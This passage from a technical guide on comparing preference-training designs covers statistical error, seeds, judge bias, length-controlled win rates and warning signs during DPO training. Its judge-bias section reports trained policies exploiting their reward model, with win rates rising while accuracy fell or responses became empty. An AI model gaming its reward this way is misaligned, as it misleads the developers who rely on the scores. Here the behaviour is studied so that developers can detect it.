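If two such models answered separate sets of prompts, the difference between their win rates would have a standard error of 2.5 points. Two equally good models would then differ by 3 points or more about 23 per cent of the time. When they answer the same prompts, some of the error cancels, because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores across prompts, the error of the difference is

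$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the error of the difference between two models' scores is usually about as large as the error of one model's score. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 and an error of 1.8 points here, so a 3-point difference is still weak evidence (p ≈ 0.09). Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so a developer comparing win rates should calculate their correlation directly.

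Part of the remaining error comes from the choice of prompts, and part from the randomness of each model's answers. Averaging over several answers per prompt reduces only the second part, which is often the larger. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, Wang found that the error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the error from the randomness of the answers. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging because, as Miller points out, it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between prompts.

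Retraining adds another source of error. A new random seed changes the order of the data, and often the responses in it, so the same design produces a somewhat different model. Oh and colleagues' win rates had standard deviations between seeds of 0.1 to 5.2 points when GPT-5 models were the judges, and up to 39 points when reward models were.

The next table combines these sources under two assumptions. The first is that the variance of the score difference on one prompt is 0.25, of which 0.05 comes from the prompts and 0.20 from the answers. The second is that a new seed changes a model's true win rate by a standard deviation of 2 points.

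| Comparison on 805 prompts | Standard error of the difference, points |
|---|---|
| Two fixed models, one answer per prompt | 1.8 |
| Two fixed models, four answers per prompt | 1.1 |
| Two designs, one training run each | 3.3 |
| Two designs, three training runs each | 2.0 |
| Two designs, ten training runs each | 1.3 |

The first two rows apply when choosing between two finished models. Comparing the designs themselves requires the larger errors in the other rows. With so few runs, the usual threshold of two standard errors is too low. If seeds are the main source of error and each design has three runs, the threshold is about 2.8 standard errors.

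Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show how much seeds can affect a comparison between designs. They trained a Llama model on pairs built in two ways, with three seeds each, and one design's success rate was 33.6 points lower than the other's. The 95 per cent interval for this difference was 28.8 to 38.0 points when they resampled only the test cases, but 0.5 to 55.7 points when they also resampled the seeds. Two of the three runs with the lower-scoring design had collapsed.

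Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ with 80 per cent probability, at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the score difference on one prompt. With $V=0.25$, detecting a 3-point difference between two fixed models takes about 2,200 prompts. With four answers per prompt, $V$ falls to 0.10 and about 870 are enough. If the prompts come in related groups, such as several questions about one text, the error is larger than these formulas imply. Miller found it three times as large on one reading test.

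### Picking a winner from many designs

Trying many designs and picking the best favours lucky ones. If all 21 pair types on the reward grid were equally good and each win rate had an independent error of 1.8 points, the highest would be expected to exceed their average by 1.9 standard errors, or 3.3 points. Shared prompts reduce this to about 2.4 points, because part of the error is common to all the models, but seed variation of 2 points would raise it to 4.5. In fact, the pair types with small gaps did much worse than the others, so the bias mainly affects the choice among the best few.

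One remedy is to demand stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The library *evalci* (2026) offers Holm's method, which applies the strictest threshold to the largest difference. The library adjusts for every comparison made, including those a developer might leave out of a report. If the error of a difference is 1.8 points, the best of 20 alternatives to a standard design would have to beat it by 5.3 points. The largest difference among all 210 pairings of 21 designs would have to be 6.5 points.

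A fresh test is usually a better use of the budget. The developer can train one model for each of the 21 designs, then retrain the best three and the standard design with five new seeds each and compare them on new prompts. This takes 41 training runs instead of the 105 needed to train every design five times. The final comparison should use only the second set of results, because luck partly determined which designs did best in the first.

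### How the judge can decide the result

Using more prompts and seeds doesn't correct a judge's bias. The risk of bias is greatest when the same reward model labels the training pairs and scores the trained models, because a policy can learn the reward model's mistakes and then score higher for them.

Oh and colleagues used the same judge for both purposes. They report that in their harmlessness experiments with the DeBERTa reward model, win rates were often above 90 per cent while accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. The averages over three seeds are less extreme. With random pairs, Qwen3 1.7B had a win rate of 97.9 per cent and lost 5.3 points of accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B lost 11.5 points on average, but its average win rate was 73.7 per cent, and both figures varied so much between seeds that one collapsed run could account for most of the loss. The averages don't show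 whether such a run also had a high win rate.

Some failures are obvious from reading the responses. When asked what naphthalene does, one trained model replied that an election had not been rigged. In a run with Gemma 2B and Beaver, a reward model for safety, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70 per cent. The judge may have preferred empty responses because they can't be harmful.

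Each judge in this study also labelled the training data, so changing the judge changed the trained model too. To separate the two effects, a developer can score every trained model with every judge. If a design wins only when scored by the judge that labelled its pairs, the model has probably learned that judge's preferences rather than improved more generally.

A single independent judge isn't enough either. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models rate responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance of the average score, and disagreements over particular responses for another 16.7 per cent. The wording of the judging prompt accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. Standard errors that ignored such choices were 53 to 70 per cent too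 small in two applications.

These figures apply to one system's score, not to the difference between two designs. A judge's leniency doesn't affect the difference if it is equal for both designs, but a preference for one design's style does. Suppose the amount by which judges favour one design varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one judge, this variation adds a standard error of 2 points, however many prompts the test uses. Averaging four judges reduces it to 1 point.

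### What length control corrects

Length is the best-known matter of style. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked a version of GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers went from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent. Their correction fits a regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{model preferred})=\sigma\!\left(\theta+\phi\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+\psi\gamma_x\right)$$

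Here $\theta$ measures the model's quality relative to the baseline, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference, and $\gamma_x$ measures the difficulty of prompt $x$. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the middle term set to zero. With this correction, the same two instructions gave win rates of 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. The correction also raised the correlation with the model ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

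Length control can change which design looks better. In Xiao and colleagues' run with 400 responses per prompt, the raw win rate was 38.4 per cent when the maximum was paired with $\mu+\sigma$ and 42.0 per cent when it was paired with the minimum, but the length-controlled win rates were almost equal. To estimate the error of a length-controlled win rate, an analyst can bootstrap over prompts, refitting the regression for both models each time. The binomial formula doesn't give this error, because $\phi$ is itself an estimate.

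The correction also becomes unreliable if a design makes nearly every answer much longer than the baseline's, because the length term is then almost constant and the regression can't separate it from $\theta$. Longer answers may also be better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared raw and length-controlled automatic win rates with human judgements of three styles of GPT-4 answer. For answers written to improve quality, the human win rate was 66.7 per cent, the raw rate was 70.2 and the length-controlled rate was 49.4. For concise answers, the figures were 10.8, 16.0 and 35.2 per cent. The raw rate was closer to the human rate for all three styles, so it is worth reporting both automatic rates along with the average length.

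### Measures that might replace training

Training several models for each comparison design is expensive, so a developer may hope to predict the result from the pairs alone. Cieślak and Łubiński tested one plausible shortcut, which is to use the scoring rule that best selects good responses. Their policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote engine designs that had to be feasible and meet a mass requirement. A critic gave each engine design a feasibility score $s_F$ and a mass score $s_M$. Some rules combined the scores as $w\,s_F+s_M$, while a hard gate discarded designs with low feasibility scores and ranked the rest by mass.

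Each rule built 4,000 DPO pairs from the same candidates. The table gives averages over three seeds. Selection efficiency is the share of the possible gain that a rule achieves when it picks one of 16 designs. The last column shows how often the hard gate finds a successful design among 16 generated by the trained model.

| Rule | Selection efficiency, per cent | Feasibility difference within pairs | Mass difference within pairs | Success after training, per cent |
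|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 92 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 75.8 |
| $w=0.005$ | 88 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 57.1 |
| $w=1$ | 10 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 59.6 |

The rule with $w=0.005$ selected almost as well as the hard gate, but training on its pairs gave a success rate 19 points lower. This success rate was no better than that for $w=1$, which was a very poor selector. Cieślak and Łubiński had predicted that $w=0.005$ would come within 4 points of the gate.

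A selector only has to find the best response, but building a pair also requires choosing a rejected one. Suppose three designs have feasibility scores of 1, 1 and 0 and mass scores of 1, 0 and 0.9. The first design ranks highest with either $w=0.005$ or $w=1$. With $w=0.005$ the second design ranks last, so a max-min pair differs only in mass, while with $w=1$ the third ranks last and the pair differs mainly in feasibility. The pairs in the experiment followed this pattern, and the policy learned a lot about mass and little about feasibility from those built with $w=0.005$.

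Comparing a rule's pairs with those of a trusted rule is useful only if the two sets are nearly the same. If two equally large sets share a fraction $o$ of their pairs and no single pair's gradient is longer than $G$, their average gradients at any given policy differ by at most $2G(1-o)$. In the study, all three rules that shared at least 79 per cent of their pairs with the gate came within 0.7 points of its result. When overlap was low, it was a poor predictor of success. A rule with $w=0.1$ shared 15 per cent of its pairs with the gate and reached 77.0 per cent success, while one with $w=0.005$ shared 21 per cent and did far worse.

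They also tried choosing the weight so that the pairs differed strongly in both properties. In a preregistered test on programs that process heart signals, this criterion did not match the gate for any of the three models. For Phi, the most informative case, the success rate was 52.3 per cent with the criterion's pairs and 71.5 per cent with the gate's. The results for the other two models are hard to interpret, because even with the gate's pairs they did no better than one fixed program used for every request.

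Measures of pair quality can still help a developer decide which designs to train on. DCRM, for instance, accounted for about a third of the variation between datasets in win-rate gains.

### A short protocol

1. Before training, choose the main measure, the number of seeds and the smallest difference that would matter. To show that two designs are equally good, the whole confidence interval must lie within that margin. With an error of 1.8 points, the interval extends 3.5 points either way, too wide for a 3-point margin.
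2. Include random pairs and the current standard design, with the same prompts, starting model, labels and steps, and record the generation cost of each.
3. Run the full comparison on two sets of models trained with the same design. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, with two samples from one model. A clear difference here is usually a sign that the error estimate is too small.
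4. Train at least three models per design and keep the collapsed runs in the results.
5. Score all the models on the same prompts with several judges that did not label the pairs. Report raw and length-controlled win rates, response length and accuracy on general benchmarks.
6. Retest the winner with new seeds and new prompts.

### Symptoms of a bad design

Some problems show up during training, before the final comparison. The DPO loss starts at $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If it stays there, the two responses may be too similar in quality, as when Xiao and colleagues paired the maximum with $\mu+2\sigma$. But a small $\beta$ or noisy labels can also keep the loss high. With $\beta=0.01$, a pair's loss is still 0.65 after the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one has risen by a factor of about 7,000. And if the better response wins only 73 per cent of labels, no model can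 have an expected loss below 0.58 on new labels for such pairs.

A very low loss with a falling win rate suggests that the policy can distinguish the responses by something other than the quality that matters, as can happen with max-min pairs from large pools. A simple test is to train a small classifier to predict the preference labels from length, format and source. If its predictions are almost perfect, the policy can probably learn the same shortcut.

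When a model's answers grow steadily longer, the chosen responses in the data are usually longer than the rejected ones. A developer should compare the growth with the length difference in the pairs. Developers should also watch for shrinking answers, since Gemma's responses became empty while its win rate rose.

Likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of the chosen responses, isn't always harmful. To tell whether it is, the developer has to sample from the policy every few hundred steps and read the answers to see what became more likely instead. If refusals turn into compliance or answers stop addressing the prompt, stopping the run and changing the pairs is better than waiting for the final win rate.
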